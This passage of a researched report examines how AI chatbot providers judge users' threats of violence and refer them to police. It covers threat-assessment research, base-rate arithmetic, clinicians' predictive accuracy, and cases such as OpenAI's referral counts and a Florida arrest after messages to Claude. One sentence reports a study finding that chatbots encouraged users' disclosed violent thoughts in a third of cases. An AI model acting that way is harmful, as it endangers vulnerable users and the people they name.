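Specific details help show whether a threat is serious, but in a chat the assistant may have supplied them. Suppose a user types that he wants to kill his boss, and the assistant replies with a scene in the company car park on a Monday morning. The user never mentioned that place or time. When judging the threat, a reviewer should consider only details that the user introduced, or that the assistant introduced and the user then pursued.

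OpenAI's June 2025 rule came close to O'Toole's high level, which she describes as an imminent and serious danger to others. Van Rootselaar's scenarios of gun violence would probably have fallen short of that level, because no target, date or preparation in those chats has been made public. In O'Toole's method, the assessor grades the words first, then looks at the person's character, family, school and social life, and may move the case up or down. Most of the threats her FBI unit saw were anonymous, so it often had only the words. A provider that assesses only the words limits itself to the same evidence, even when it has an account with a name and months of history.

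### The pathway to an attack

Assessors picture planned violence as a path that a person can follow or leave. The training slides *Warning Behaviors* (2016) list six steps: grievance, ideation, research and planning, preparation, breach and attack. In ideation, the person starts to see violence as an answer to the grievance. Breach means getting past whatever protects the target, such as a guard or a locked door.

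In *The Role of Warning Behaviors in Threat Assessment* (2012), the forensic psychologist Reid Meloy and three co-authors proposed eight "warning behaviours", signs that someone may be moving along this path. The last column below gives examples of how each could appear in a chat.

| Warning behaviour | Meaning | Possible sign in a chat |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Research, planning or preparation for an attack | Questions about when a building is unguarded |
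| Fixation | Growing preoccupation with a person or cause | Every conversation returns to the same former partner |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior, or identifying with earlier attackers | Admiration for a particular school shooter |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, separate from the plan, that tests whether the person can do it | An account of hurting an animal for the first time |
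| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity around the target | Several trips past the target's house in a week |
| Leakage | Telling a third party about the intention | Telling the assistant |
| Directly communicated threat | Telling the target or the police | A request for help in wording a threatening message |
| Last resort | Desperation that leaves violence as the only way out | "There's nothing else left to try" |

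Energy bursts are easy to overlook because each activity may be innocuous. They usually come in the days or weeks before an attack, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services. Leakage is the behaviour a provider is best placed to see. Meloy and O'Toole defined it broadly enough to include diaries and future means of communication, so it covers confiding in a chatbot.

Most research on these behaviours describes only attackers. Comparisons with people who caused alarm but never attacked are rarer and more useful. *Perceived Proximal Warning Behaviors in Cases of Severe Targeted Violence* (Ahlig, Allwinn and colleagues, 2025) cites a small comparison of school attackers with other students who had caused concern. It found pathway, fixation, identification, novel aggression and last resort more often among the attackers, but not leakage.

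*Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* (Almond, Zamany and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 257 adults in the United States and Canada who said they had threatened someone. Of the 133 who said they had then been violent, 68 per cent reported pathway behaviour and 61 per cent leakage, compared with 19 and 14 per cent of the 124 who had not been violent. (The paper prints lower percentages because it divides most of these counts by the whole sample.) The gap was much smaller for direct threats, at 83 and 73 per cent. When the researchers analysed the behaviours together, pathway, energy burst and novel aggression predicted violence best, each raising the odds three- or fourfold.

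Those numbers may be unreliable. The online survey paid $7.50 and was open only to people who said they had made a threat, and 24 of the 257 respondents reported committing or attempting homicide, a surprisingly high number. People who tick "yes" to everything would produce the same pattern, in which all the behaviours rise together. The survey also counted shoving and spitting as violence. The finding about pathway behaviour is more believable than the rest because the school comparison supports it.

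Ahlig and colleagues used court and police files to date every warning behaviour that other people had noticed before 11 German school attacks. In the median case, the first sign of research or preparation came about a year before the attack. The attackers first leaked their intentions between 70 days and almost six years before the attack. In eight of the 11 cases, the attacker leaked or threatened again on the day of the attack or the day before. Someone who states an intention today may therefore have held it for years or be a day from acting on it. The statement may not show which, so any rule that requires a threat to sound imminent has a serious weakness.

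### Why leakage is common among attackers and weak as proof

In studies of attackers, most had told someone about their plans. Meloy and O'Toole report that at least one other person knew beforehand in 81 per cent of the 37 school attacks in a Secret Service study, and that two-thirds of a sample of 30 adult mass murderers had leaked their plans. They also report that all the shooters in O'Toole's FBI study had leaked something, although she counted poems, doodles and tattoos as leaks. Ahlig and colleagues cite a 2021 Secret Service study of foiled school plots, in which 94 per cent of the plotters had told others. That figure is probably too high for plots in general, because a plot that nobody hears about is hard to foil.

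These studies started with attackers and looked back at what they had said, so they don't show how likely someone who makes such a statement is to attack, which is what a reviewer has to judge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten users of an assistant will attack someone this year and eight of them mention it in a chat, while 100,000 other users say, in anger or as a joke, that they want to kill someone. Then 80 per cent of the attackers mentioned it, but only eight of the 100,008 people who made such statements were attackers. The two shares will differ widely wherever threats are common and attacks are rare, as in Texas, where schools recorded an average of four threats each in 2021–22.

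The same reasoning may explain why leakage did not separate the school attackers from other worrying students, who had worried people because of something they had said or written. Leakage is a good reason to open a case, but when every case contains it, the reviewer needs something else to tell them apart.

### What people did after making a threat

Dewey Cornell, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, developed a model in which a school team first decides whether a threat is transient or substantive. A transient threat is a joke, a figure of speech or an outburst with no lasting intention to do harm, and the student can usually resolve it by explaining and apologising. A substantive threat expresses a lasting intention to do harm. Teams presume that a threat is substantive if the student gives plausible details, repeats it over time, has made plans, recruits helpers or has a weapon.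 If they are in doubt, they treat it as substantive.

*Guidelines for Student Threat Assessment* (Cornell et al., 2004) reported a trial in 35 schools, where teams judged about 70 per cent of 188 threats to be transient. As far as the schools knew, no student carried out the threatened violence. Some of the threats may still have been serious, because the teams stepped in when they thought a threat was substantive and may have prevented violence. *Student Threat Assessment as a Standard School Safety Practice* (Cornell et al., 2018), a later study of 1,865 Virginia cases, found that the odds of a student trying to carry out a threat were about 12 times higher if the team had called it serious. The schools reported the label and the outcome together, so some teams may have called a threat serious because the student had tried to act on it.

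Adults convicted of threatening to kill are a far more dangerous group. Courts in the Australian state of Victoria convicted 668 people of this offence in 1993 and 1994. *Threats to kill* (Warren, Mullen and colleagues, 2007) traced 613 of them in police records ten years later. By then 44 per cent had a further conviction for violence, 19 people (3 per cent) had committed a homicide, another eight had attempted murder, and 16 had killed themselves.

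The 44 per cent figure counts people convicted of any violent offence, against anyone, over ten years. Only 14 per cent of the group offended again against the person they had threatened, including by stalking or making further threats. Five people, about one in 120, killed the person they had threatened. For six in ten of the group, the threat had been a minor part of a more serious crime. Among those whose threat was the main or only offence and who were not sent to prison, 33 per cent were later convicted of a violent offence.

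The study refutes the old claim that death threats are unrelated to later violence, but it is much weaker evidence about chatbot users. Under the law in Victoria, the threat had to frighten the victim. The victim then had to go to the police, which only about 30 per cent of people who receive frightening threats do, and a court had to convict. A threat typed to a chatbot has been through none of these steps. Even among convicted people, the risk varies from place to place. In England and Wales, about 0.8 per cent of those convicted of threats to kill were convicted of homicide within the next 20 years. The true rates of violence are higher in both places because much violence does not lead to a conviction.

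### A list for reviewing a chat

Fein and Vossekuil's guide includes questions for investigators to ask about a case. The list below adapts those questions to a chat and adds points from O'Toole's levels and Meloy's warning behaviours.

| Item | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Target | A real person, group or place that the user could find |
| Motive | A grievance, a wish for revenge or fame, or a wish to die in the attack |
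| Means | A weapon or method that the user has or could get |
| Access | Whether the user lives, works or studies with the target, or knows the target's movements |
| Timing | A date, a deadline, an anniversary or an event such as a court hearing |
| Preparation | Buying supplies, watching the target, asking about security, hiding traces, saying goodbye |
| Rehearsal | Practising with a weapon, visiting the place, trying out violence on something else |
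| Change over time | More frequent or more specific talk, a move from complaints to logistics, a recent loss |
| What holds the person back | People they care about, plans for the future, fear of prison, treatment, a request for help |

O'Toole warned that no particular number of danger signs identifies an attacker, so adding up the rows would give false precision. Preparation and rehearsal should count most, because they take effort that people who are only angry rarely make. The next section covers how well formal scoring instruments work.

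Fein and Vossekuil suggest that when someone has shown only an odd interest in a target, the investigator should presume they are harmless and look for evidence that they are not. Once the person has sought or used a weapon in connection with that interest, the investigator should presume danger and look for evidence against it, such as an innocent reason for having the weapon. A reviewer can do the same with a chat, but the trigger for presuming danger has to be wider than a purchase, because 68 per cent of school attackers got their weapon from their own home or a relative's, according to the FBI. A teenager with access to a father's gun cabinet doesn't need to buy a gun and may not ask the assistant about getting one.

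A threat can be serious even if the user names no target or keeps changing it. Many people in the Secret Service study considered several targets, and some chose the one they could reach. Arthur Bremer wanted to shoot President Nixon, could not get close enough, and shot Governor George Wallace instead. Someone who wants fame or wants to die may attack whoever is available.

The last row needs the most judgement. A few of the attackers and near-attackers had sent anonymous threats because they half hoped someone would stop them. A user who asks to be stopped is both showing restraint and giving a warning, so a reviewer who counts only the restraint will close a case that should stay open. Talk of suicide also belongs in this row, because a person who expects to die has less to fear from the consequences. Five of the 11 German attackers killed themselves. OpenAI's August 2025 policy ruled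 out referring self-harm cases to police, so a reviewer under such a policy has to check for danger to others before filing a case as self-harm.

### What a chat hides and what it shows

A chat shows a user's history, such as a record of violence or earlier police visits, only if the user mentions it. Typed words carry little tone. A user may falsely claim to own a rifle, or may never mention one they do own. Fein and Vossekuil told investigators to corroborate every important fact through receipts, records and witnesses, but a reviewer can corroborate hardly any of the facts in a chat this way.

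Asking the user only partly settles whether a threat is serious. Campus Safety's *Part 1: How School Shooters Manipulate Others* reports that FBI analysts studied how 20 school shooters responded when people around them raised concerns, and found that most often they responded with deception. This makes a denial weak evidence of safety, though an admission still strongly suggests danger. Questioning someone in person can also fail. Police in Finland interviewed Matti Saari about videos of himself firing a gun, found that he had a valid licence and let him keep the weapon the day before he killed ten people at his school.

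A chat log shows repetition and change over weeks unusually well, because it keeps the user's exact words in order, with the time of each. Ahlig and colleagues had to piece together each attacker's history from court files, and they left out behaviours that nobody could date. No one had seen the whole of any history as it happened. A friend had heard one remark and a teacher another, and German schools had no duty to record such things or pass them on. With a chat log, a reviewer can see whether a user who raged about a colleague in March had dropped the subject by April or had begun asking about the colleague's shifts.

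Earlier messages help a reviewer judge a threat only if the provider has kept them and the reviewer reads them. Deleted chats, second accounts and other companies' assistants leave gaps. Even with a complete transcript, experts can disagree about when the danger began. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) had five psychologists mark when risk appeared in simulated conversations. The psychologists mostly agreed on whether there was risk, but when they disagreed about the moment it appeared, they were about two turns apart on average. A rule that depends on one decisive sentence will therefore treat similar users differently.

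### Four look-alikes

Most people who write about murder don't intend to hurt anyone, but O'Toole listed stories, poems and essays among the forms that leakage takes, so a reviewer can't dismiss a chat because the user called it a story. It helps to consider whether the details a user asks for would serve the story. A novelist needs a scene to convince readers but has little use for a real school's timetable. Concern should rise if characters share names with people in the user's life, if the user asks whether a method would work outside the story, or if practical questions continue after the user has lost interest in the plot. Many writers research thoroughly, so one precise question is weak evidence of a real threat.

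Venting is what is most often mistaken for a serious threat, and it corresponds to Cornell's transient threat. It tends to be loud, short of detail and tied to something that has just happened, and it fades as the person calms down or sobers up. What the user says the next day is the most informative evidence. But a listener who hears a lot of venting can start to overlook serious threats. Charles Whitman told a university psychiatrist in 1966 that he had fantasised about "going up on the tower with a deer rifle and shooting people". The psychiatrist took no action, and later explained that other students often said similar things. Five months after the session, Whitman killed 14 people from the tower. By O'Toole's standards, his threat was well above low-level, because he had mentioned a place, a weapon and a method, and had said that he had beaten his wife. However, hindsight makes the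 danger look obvious, and most students who made similar remarks never acted on them.

Intrusive thoughts are common, unwanted images or impulses that horrify the person who has them. In *New mothers' thoughts of harm related to the newborn*, Fairbrother and Woody (2008) found that close to half of the new mothers they studied had had unwanted thoughts of deliberately harming their baby. In obsessive-compulsive disorder, such thoughts can take up much of a person's day. A user might write: "I keep picturing myself stabbing my son, and I've hidden the knives." A crude checklist would rate this message as high risk because it contains a target, a weapon and a repeated thought. But the user is trying to prevent harm. They hide the knives, avoid being alone with the child and repeatedly ask whether they are dangerous. Someone on the pathway to violence tends to feel satisfaction or a sense of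 justice instead of horror, and to take steps towards the target. A user who hears a voice ordering an attack is a different case, and Fein and Vossekuil told investigators to ask whether the person had acted on such beliefs.

The fourth look-alike is fear of someone else's violence. "He's going to kill her when she leaves him" contains a threat, a target and a trigger, but the user may be the woman's sister, or the woman herself asking how to get out safely. The first step is to establish who would do the harm, and detectors may have had little training in this. The harm-to-others cases in the test by Areias and colleagues were rewritten accounts, all told by the person who meant to do the harm. A detector could do well on them without having to distinguish someone making a threat from a frightened relative. Confusing the two would send police looking for the wrong person, and an alert to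 a named contact could reach the abuser.

A reviewer should not close a case as a false alarm just because the user is a witness. In most school attacks somebody knew beforehand, and often did nothing because they did not take it seriously. Saari's half-sister heard him say that maybe he should go to his school and start shooting, and thought he was joking. Someone in that position today might ask a chatbot whether to worry, and that conversation could contain better evidence than anything the attacker types, because the witness may know whether there is a gun in the house. Some users are both frightened and dangerous, such as a man who says he will kill his brother before his brother kills him. In that case the reviewer has to assess both brothers against the list.

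## How rare violence is and what that does to accuracy

When an assistant has a billion users, far more messages about violence come from novelists, angry employees and frightened relatives than from future attackers. Even a very accurate detector will therefore raise mostly false alarms unless later checks remove them. How many remain depends on how well those checks work and on the base rate of violence among chatbot users, which nobody knows.

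### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that a system flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous. People easily mistake sensitivity for precision, but a system that flags 90 per cent of dangerous cases may still flag mostly harmless ones.

Mossman (2000), in *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, illustrates how rarity affects accuracy with an airport metal detector. Suppose one passenger in 1,000 carries a weapon, and the alarm sounds for 99.9 per cent of armed passengers and 10 per cent of unarmed ones. Out of a million passengers, the detector catches 999 of the 1,000 who are armed but also sounds for 99,900 who are not, so 99 per cent of its alarms are false.

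Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a useless measure here. A switched-off detector would classify 99.9 per cent of passengers correctly, compared with 90 per cent for the working one. Likewise, if one user in a million goes on to attack, a provider could truthfully claim 99.9999 per cent accuracy for a system that never flags anyone.

Bayes' rule gives the precision. The flagged users fall into two groups. The dangerous ones make up a share of all users equal to the base rate times the sensitivity. The harmless ones make up a share equal to the rest of the population times the false alarm rate, which is one minus the specificity. Precision is the first group divided by both groups together:

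$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{base rate} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{base rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{base rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})}$$

The same rule is simpler in odds, meaning the number of dangerous users for each harmless one:

$$\text{odds after a flag} = \text{odds before it} \times \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1 - \text{specificity}}$$

Statisticians call the fraction on the right the likelihood ratio. It measures how much a flag should change the odds. For the metal detector it is about 10, which is good evidence but only raises starting odds of 1 to 999 to about 10 to 999.

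### An illustrative example with three stages

All the numbers in this example are invented. In one year, 1,000 of an assistant's billion users tell it they intend to attack someone and then carry out the attack. A classifier scores every user's chats, human reviewers read the chats it flags, and investigators look into the cases reviewers forward to them.

| Stage | Sensitivity | Specificity | Attackers still flagged | Harmless users still flagged | Precision |
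|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 90% | 99.9% | 900 | about 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| Human review | 80% | 99% | 720 | about 10,000 | 6.7% |
| Investigation | 80% | 95% | 576 | about 500 | 54% |

If the provider sent the classifier's flags straight to police, it would report about 2,700 people a day, and roughly one in 1,100 would be an attacker. After all three stages, more than half of the reports concern a real attacker, but 424 attackers go unreported. The classifier misses 100 of them, and reviewers and investigators wrongly dismiss the other 324.

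The likelihood ratios of the three stages are 900, 80 and 16. Their product is about 1.15 million, just enough to turn odds of one to a million into slightly better than even. Most of this increase comes from specificity. A classifier that caught every attacker would add only 64 to the 576 attackers flagged at the end. If its specificity rose from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent instead, the number of harmless users flagged at the end would fall from 500 to 50, and precision would rise to 92 per cent.

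Precision is just as sensitive to the base rate. The same system would have a precision of 92 per cent if there were 10,000 attackers among the billion users instead of 1,000, and 10 per cent if there were 100. A provider could therefore know exactly how its classifier and staff perform and still not know whether most of its referrals are justified.

The example is also optimistic, because it assumes each stage makes its mistakes independently of the one before. The million harmless users who reach a reviewer are those whose messages looked dangerous to the classifier, such as the author of a thriller in the form of a killer's diary. The features that misled the classifier are likely to mislead a reviewer too. Suppose reviewers clear only 90 per cent of these harmless users instead of 99, and investigators clear only 80 per cent of the rest instead of 95. About 20,000 harmless people then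 remain, and precision falls from 54 to 2.8 per cent. Neither a test on ordinary chats nor one in which half the chats were real threats would reveal the problem.

An attacker whose messages are blatant enough for the classifier to flag is probably also easier for a reviewer to recognise, so more than 576 attackers might remain after review and investigation. But even if reviewers and investigators dismissed none of the 900 attackers they saw, precision would still be only 4.3 per cent because of the 20,000 harmless people.

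A later stage therefore adds most when it uses evidence that the earlier one lacked. A second reader of the same transcript will make many of the same mistakes as the first. An investigator who checks the user's public posts, or an officer who looks up a gun licence, has a better chance of correcting them. OpenAI gives a similar reason for human review, saying that automated systems can pick up worrying signals without fully capturing intent or nuance. Its reviewers can help much more if they read the surrounding conversation and the account's history than if they see only the flagged message.

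The example also counts people, while a real classifier usually scores messages or conversations. If the 99.9 per cent specificity applied to each conversation, a harmless user with 200 conversations a year would have about an 18 per cent chance of triggering at least one false alarm, or about 180 million people across a billion users. The true figure would be lower, because false alarms cluster in the accounts of people such as crime writers. A published specificity means little unless the provider explains whether it counts messages, conversations or users.

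### How common violent thoughts are

Most people have imagined killing someone. Kenrick and Sheets (1993) asked American undergraduates about the last time they had done so, and 68 per cent described at least one homicidal fantasy, as did 69 per cent in a follow-up. The evolutionary psychologist David Buss reported higher figures in his 2005 book *The Murderer Next Door*. According to the Dayton Daily News, 91 per cent of men and 84 per cent of women told him they had had at least one vivid homicidal fantasy. His research covered 5,000 people, 375 of them murderers (UT News, *Human nature mating motives may lead to murder book theorizes*, 2005). The sample isn't a cross-section of the public, but the murderers are too few to account for such high percentages.

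Some details that make a threat sound serious are also common in harmless fantasies. In *The material culture of homicidal fantasies*, Crabb asked ordinary undergraduates to describe a recent homicidal fantasy. Most fantasies followed a frustrating or threatening encounter with another person, and most involved a gun, knife, club or other weapon rather than bare hands. So when a user is furious with a real person and mentions a knife, those details match a typical fantasy.

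The surveys don't give a base rate for chats, because they asked about private thoughts, mostly over a whole lifetime, and few people type such thoughts to an assistant in any given year. Even so, if 1 per cent of a billion users did, that would be 10 million people, or 10,000 for each attacker in the example.

Published data on real chats don't show how often users threaten to harm others. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people whose use of chatbots had harmed them psychologically. When these users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged the thoughts in a third of cases. That finding about chatbots' replies is alarming, but the study can't show how often ordinary users voice such thoughts, because the researchers sought out people who had come to harm and kept only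 logs with signs of delusion. OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show signs of suicidal intent, but there seems to be no public equivalent for threats to other people.

### OpenAI's referral count

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, a pace of over 800 a year. The Wall Street Journal had earlier put the usual number at 15 to 30 a year. If both figures count the same thing, referrals have risen at least 25-fold. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI loosened its rule for referrals after Tumbler Ridge, but users may also be making more threats, or the classifier may be catching more of them.

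Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI's announcement did not give the number of users or conversations behind the referrals, the countries or agencies that received them, the number of arrests, or the total for any earlier quarter. Without such figures, nobody outside the company can calculate how accurate the referrals are. The three-stage example ends with about 1,080 referrals a year, not far from OpenAI's pace, but OpenAI's precision could still be very different from the example's 54 per cent, since 800 referrals could include 400 future attackers or four.

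OpenAI said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and linked to two news reports in support. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a farmer in Brazil accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He was therefore detained in June, so the referral came before the quarter OpenAI was reporting on.

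The Brazilian case also shows how hard it would be to count successes. The man's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Even a conviction would not prove that he would have killed the boy. Two chosen cases would be weak evidence about the other referrals even if both were clear successes.

OpenAI can publish regular counts. Its *Trust & transparency* page shows that in the first half of 2026 the company received 28 emergency requests for user data from governments and filed 126,597 reports with the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material. It has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027 (see also Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*), but according to Rijo, it has not committed to any particular figures.

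The number of users at each stage, from flag to referral, would show how selective the process is, while the total number of referrals alone would not help much. Estimating precision would also require police to tell OpenAI what they found. Sensitivity would be even harder to estimate, because it requires counting the attackers who had talked to ChatGPT but whom OpenAI never reported.

### How well clinicians and instruments predict violence

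The example's reviewers and investigators are very good at their jobs. Research on trained professionals gives some idea of whether real ones could be.

In 1981 the psychologist John Monahan concluded from the best available studies that at most one in three of psychiatrists' and psychologists' predictions of violence were right. American courts repeated the figure for years. Mossman showed that clinicians could have real skill and still be right this rarely. In one of the studies, clinicians expected 49 of 435 people to be violent, and 35 per cent of the 49 were violent within five years. But only 8 per cent of those they had judged safe were violent. The clinicians were wrong about most of the people they considered dangerous because only 11 per cent of the whole group were violent. The American Psychiatric Association's argument in Tarasoff, that therapists' forecasts of violence are wrong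 more often than right, could therefore be true even of skilled therapists.

Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993), in *The accuracy of predictions of violence to others*, ran a more careful test at a psychiatric emergency department. They followed 357 patients whom clinicians expected to be violent, along with other patients matched for age, race, sex and admission status. This matching meant clinicians could not appear accurate just by knowing, say, that young men are more violent than old women. Over six months, 53 per cent of the first group were violent, compared with 36 per cent of the second. For female patients, the clinicians did no better than chance. Both percentages are so high because the researchers interviewed patients and people who knew them as well as checking official records, and counted laying hands on someone as violence.

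Since the 1980s clinicians have increasingly used structured instruments. Some add up fixed factors, such as age and past offences, to produce a score. With others, a professional works through a set list and then judges the risk to be low, moderate or high. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) pooled 73 samples with nearly 25,000 people, mostly offenders and psychiatric patients. When a moderate or high rating counted as a prediction of violence, the instruments for violence had a sensitivity of 92 per cent and a specificity of 36 per cent. In the typical sample, such a rating raised the estimated chance that a person would be violent from 32 per cent to 41 per cent.

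The instruments did better at identifying people who were safe, as 91 per cent of those rated low risk were not violent. That helps a hospital decide whom to discharge, but it is of little use to a chatbot provider because nearly all its users are safe.

Newer work has not found a large improvement. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 36 instruments in patients discharged from secure hospitals. Most studies reported the area under the curve, which is the chance that an instrument gives a higher score to a randomly chosen violent person than to a randomly chosen non-violent one. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect instrument 1. The pooled results for violent reoffending ran from 0.64 to 0.72, similar to Mossman's averages of 0.67 to 0.72 for unaided clinicians, though the patients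 were different.

Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies as at high risk of bias. Only one of the 50 had tested calibration, which is whether people given a 10 per cent risk turn out violent about 10 per cent of the time. A provider that wants to act above a stated probability of violence needs calibration more than anything else. The label "high risk" also has no fixed meaning, since Singh, Fazel and colleagues found in *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk* that studies often failed to report how many people with that label became violent.

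If the investigators in the example were only as accurate as the instruments that Fazel and colleagues reviewed, they would keep 662 of the 720 attackers but also 6,400 of the 10,000 harmless users, and the final precision would be 9 per cent instead of 54. Ogonah and colleagues found sensitivities up to 80 per cent and specificities up to 85 per cent. An instrument with both of those highest figures would bring precision to 28 per cent.

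This comparison is somewhat unfair to investigators. The patients in these studies were hard to tell apart because many of them had been violent before. An investigator has an easier task if, for example, a flagged user turns out to have published six crime novels. The instruments also predict any violent offence over several years, while a provider is looking for a particular attack that someone has talked about. But the clinicians had met their patients and had their records, and completing an instrument typically takes a team of professionals many hours. None of these studies tested judgements made from a chat log. An investigation that finds new facts could reach the 95 per cent specificity in the example, but there is no evidence yet that any provider does.

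### Managing risk instead of predicting it

Threat assessors often reply that their job is to reduce the risk of violence, not to predict it. They might settle a grievance, arrange treatment or get a gun out of the house. If they succeed, no violence occurs, so a forecast of violence that proves wrong may mean the intervention worked. Fazel and colleagues partly support this view. They judged the instruments moderately good for guiding treatment and management, but not good enough to be the only basis for detaining or releasing someone.

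Low precision matters less when the response would help even a person who was never going to attack. One user studied by Moore and colleagues believed that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees therefore had to die. That user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. If the user would never have attacked anyone, escalating would have counted as a false alarm under the definitions used here, even though the user clearly needed help.

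Management still requires prediction. A team with time for 50 people must choose which 50, and it will choose badly if its judgements are no better than chance. Management also requires continuing contact. The school teams in Virginia could talk to a student on Monday, telephone the parents and check again on Friday. A provider can't visit anyone or lock up a gun. By itself, it can only change how the assistant responds, which is easy enough to do for thousands of harmless users. For anything more, it has to hand the case to someone else, usually the police, and a user flagged by mistake may not see a police visit as help.

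## What false alarms and misses cost

A mistaken safety question in the chat costs a user a few seconds of annoyance. A mistaken referral can cost far more.

### The person wrongly reported

Police who act on a referral arrive believing that the person inside may be violent. Most such visits end without injury, but in 2017 an officer in Wichita, Kansas, shot and killed Andrew Finch, an unarmed man, at his front door after a hoax caller reported a killing at the address. A provider acts in good faith and can send the user's actual words, so its referrals should be less dangerous than hoax calls, but some risk remains because the officers still don't know who will open the door.

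A company's report can also put someone in jail quickly. In December 2024, a health insurer told the FBI about an angry customer in Lakeland, Florida, whose words echoed the killing of an insurance executive in New York six days earlier. The FBI called the local police the same day, and an officer went to her home (WUSF, 2024). She said she owned no guns and was not a threat (Lloyd, 2024), but police charged her with threatening a mass shooting or an act of terrorism and booked her into the county jail. Arrest records in Florida are generally public, so an employer can find one before any court has looked at the evidence.

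Police may take someone to hospital instead of arresting them. Florida's Baker Act allows an involuntary psychiatric examination of a person who seems dangerous to themselves or others. WGCU's *Baker Act Nightmare* (2025) describes a woman's federal lawsuit over such a trip with a Lee County deputy. In a sworn statement, she said she had been calm and expected an ordinary ride, and that the deputy followed her into the women's bathroom and demanded her purse. These are her allegations, and the case did not involve a chatbot, but a referral can lead to the same kind of trip.

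A referral may also expose secrets unrelated to the threat. A user may have told the assistant about an affair, an illness or a relative's immigration status, and Cheon and colleagues note that a provider may send police the full conversation along with account information. Files that an organisation gathers for safety can then reach outsiders. Reporters who requested records about school monitoring software received almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted student documents, according to Newsday, and anyone with the link could have read them.

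### The Florida Claude case

According to an arrest report, a 30-year-old woman from Bonita Springs, Florida, wrote to Anthropic's assistant Claude at 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026 that she was going to "shoot up the sheriff's" right then. Twenty hours later, she wrote that this was the "100% last chance" and that she had got a new gun that day. Dellinger (2026) quotes both messages in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*.

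Anthropic's monitoring software flagged the woman's messages, and human reviewers read them and alerted the police. The Lee County Sheriff's Office, which she had allegedly threatened, arrested her at home without incident and took over the investigation. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that court records list a felony charge filed on 30 September. The charge carries up to 15 years in prison. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment for 2 November.

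Sheriff Carmine Marceno said the woman explained that she uses AI like a "diary". He defended the arrest, saying police have to take such threats seriously, and warned users that they are "never truly anonymous". Anthropic had not commented publicly, according to Constantin's article.

The case for the referral is strong. The woman named a real target near her home, said she had a weapon, and wrote as if she had no other options left. Her second message was more worrying than her first. Even OpenAI's June 2025 rule, which required a credible and imminent risk, would probably have allowed a report. If she had driven to the sheriff's office with a gun, few people would have excused Anthropic for reading those messages and not reporting them.

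Other details, however, fit venting. She had said "right now" but was still typing 20 hours later, and she was angry, swearing and writing late at night. Neither TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary, then Anthropic reported an entry* (2026) nor Wilkins's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026) mentions deputies finding a gun, a plan or any sign that she had gone near the building. Cheon and colleagues use the case to illustrate the danger that police will investigate someone who wrote threatening words but never prepared to act on them.

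Anthropic may have been right to report her and the state wrong to charge her. Cheon and colleagues argue that using a conversation for punishment needs its own justification, even when sending it to police to prevent harm was justified. Once deputies had spoken to the woman and established whether she had a gun, they had options besides a charge. For example, Florida police can ask a judge to order guns removed from a dangerous person. A charge lets a court hold her or set conditions, but it also means people who confide violent thoughts to an assistant risk a felony record as well as a police visit.

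She could not easily have learned in advance what would lead Anthropic to report her. Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure that is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. Its support page describes a narrower exception for emergencies that may cause imminent physical harm or death. Cheon and colleagues compared the public documents of six American AI companies and found that none explained whether its broad or narrow provisions took precedence, or whether it would tell users that it had reported them. This uncertainty may soon affect more users. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counted at least three such conversations that had reached police since August.

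### Whether words typed to a machine are a threat

Section 836.10 of the *2024 Florida Statutes* (Florida Senate, 2024) makes it a crime to send, post or transmit a written threat to kill or injure someone, or to carry out a mass shooting, "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". Read literally, this covers a threat written in a chat with Claude, because Anthropic's staff can read the chat.

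Under the literal reading, the same words would be legal in a paper notebook or in a chat with a model running on the woman's own laptop, but a felony in an online document that the storage company's employees could open. The provider's own monitoring would meet part of the definition of the crime. A court could avoid this odd result by holding that the writer must send the threat to some human audience, though the statute doesn't expressly say so.

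Older Florida cases help the woman less than they seem to. In *Timothy Ryan O'Leary v. State of Florida* (Van Nortwick, 2013), an appeal court held that a man had "sent" a threat by posting it on Facebook, where his friends could see it. The judge added that if he had wanted to write for himself, he could have used a private journal, a diary or another medium "not accessible by other people". The woman says she was using Claude as a diary, but other people could read what she wrote there. In *J.A.W. v. State* (2016), a threat on Twitter reached a school through the writer's followers, monitoring software and the police, and the court refused to hold the writer responsible for its being passed on. At the time, a threat had to reach the person threatened or a relative, but the legislature has since removed that requirement.

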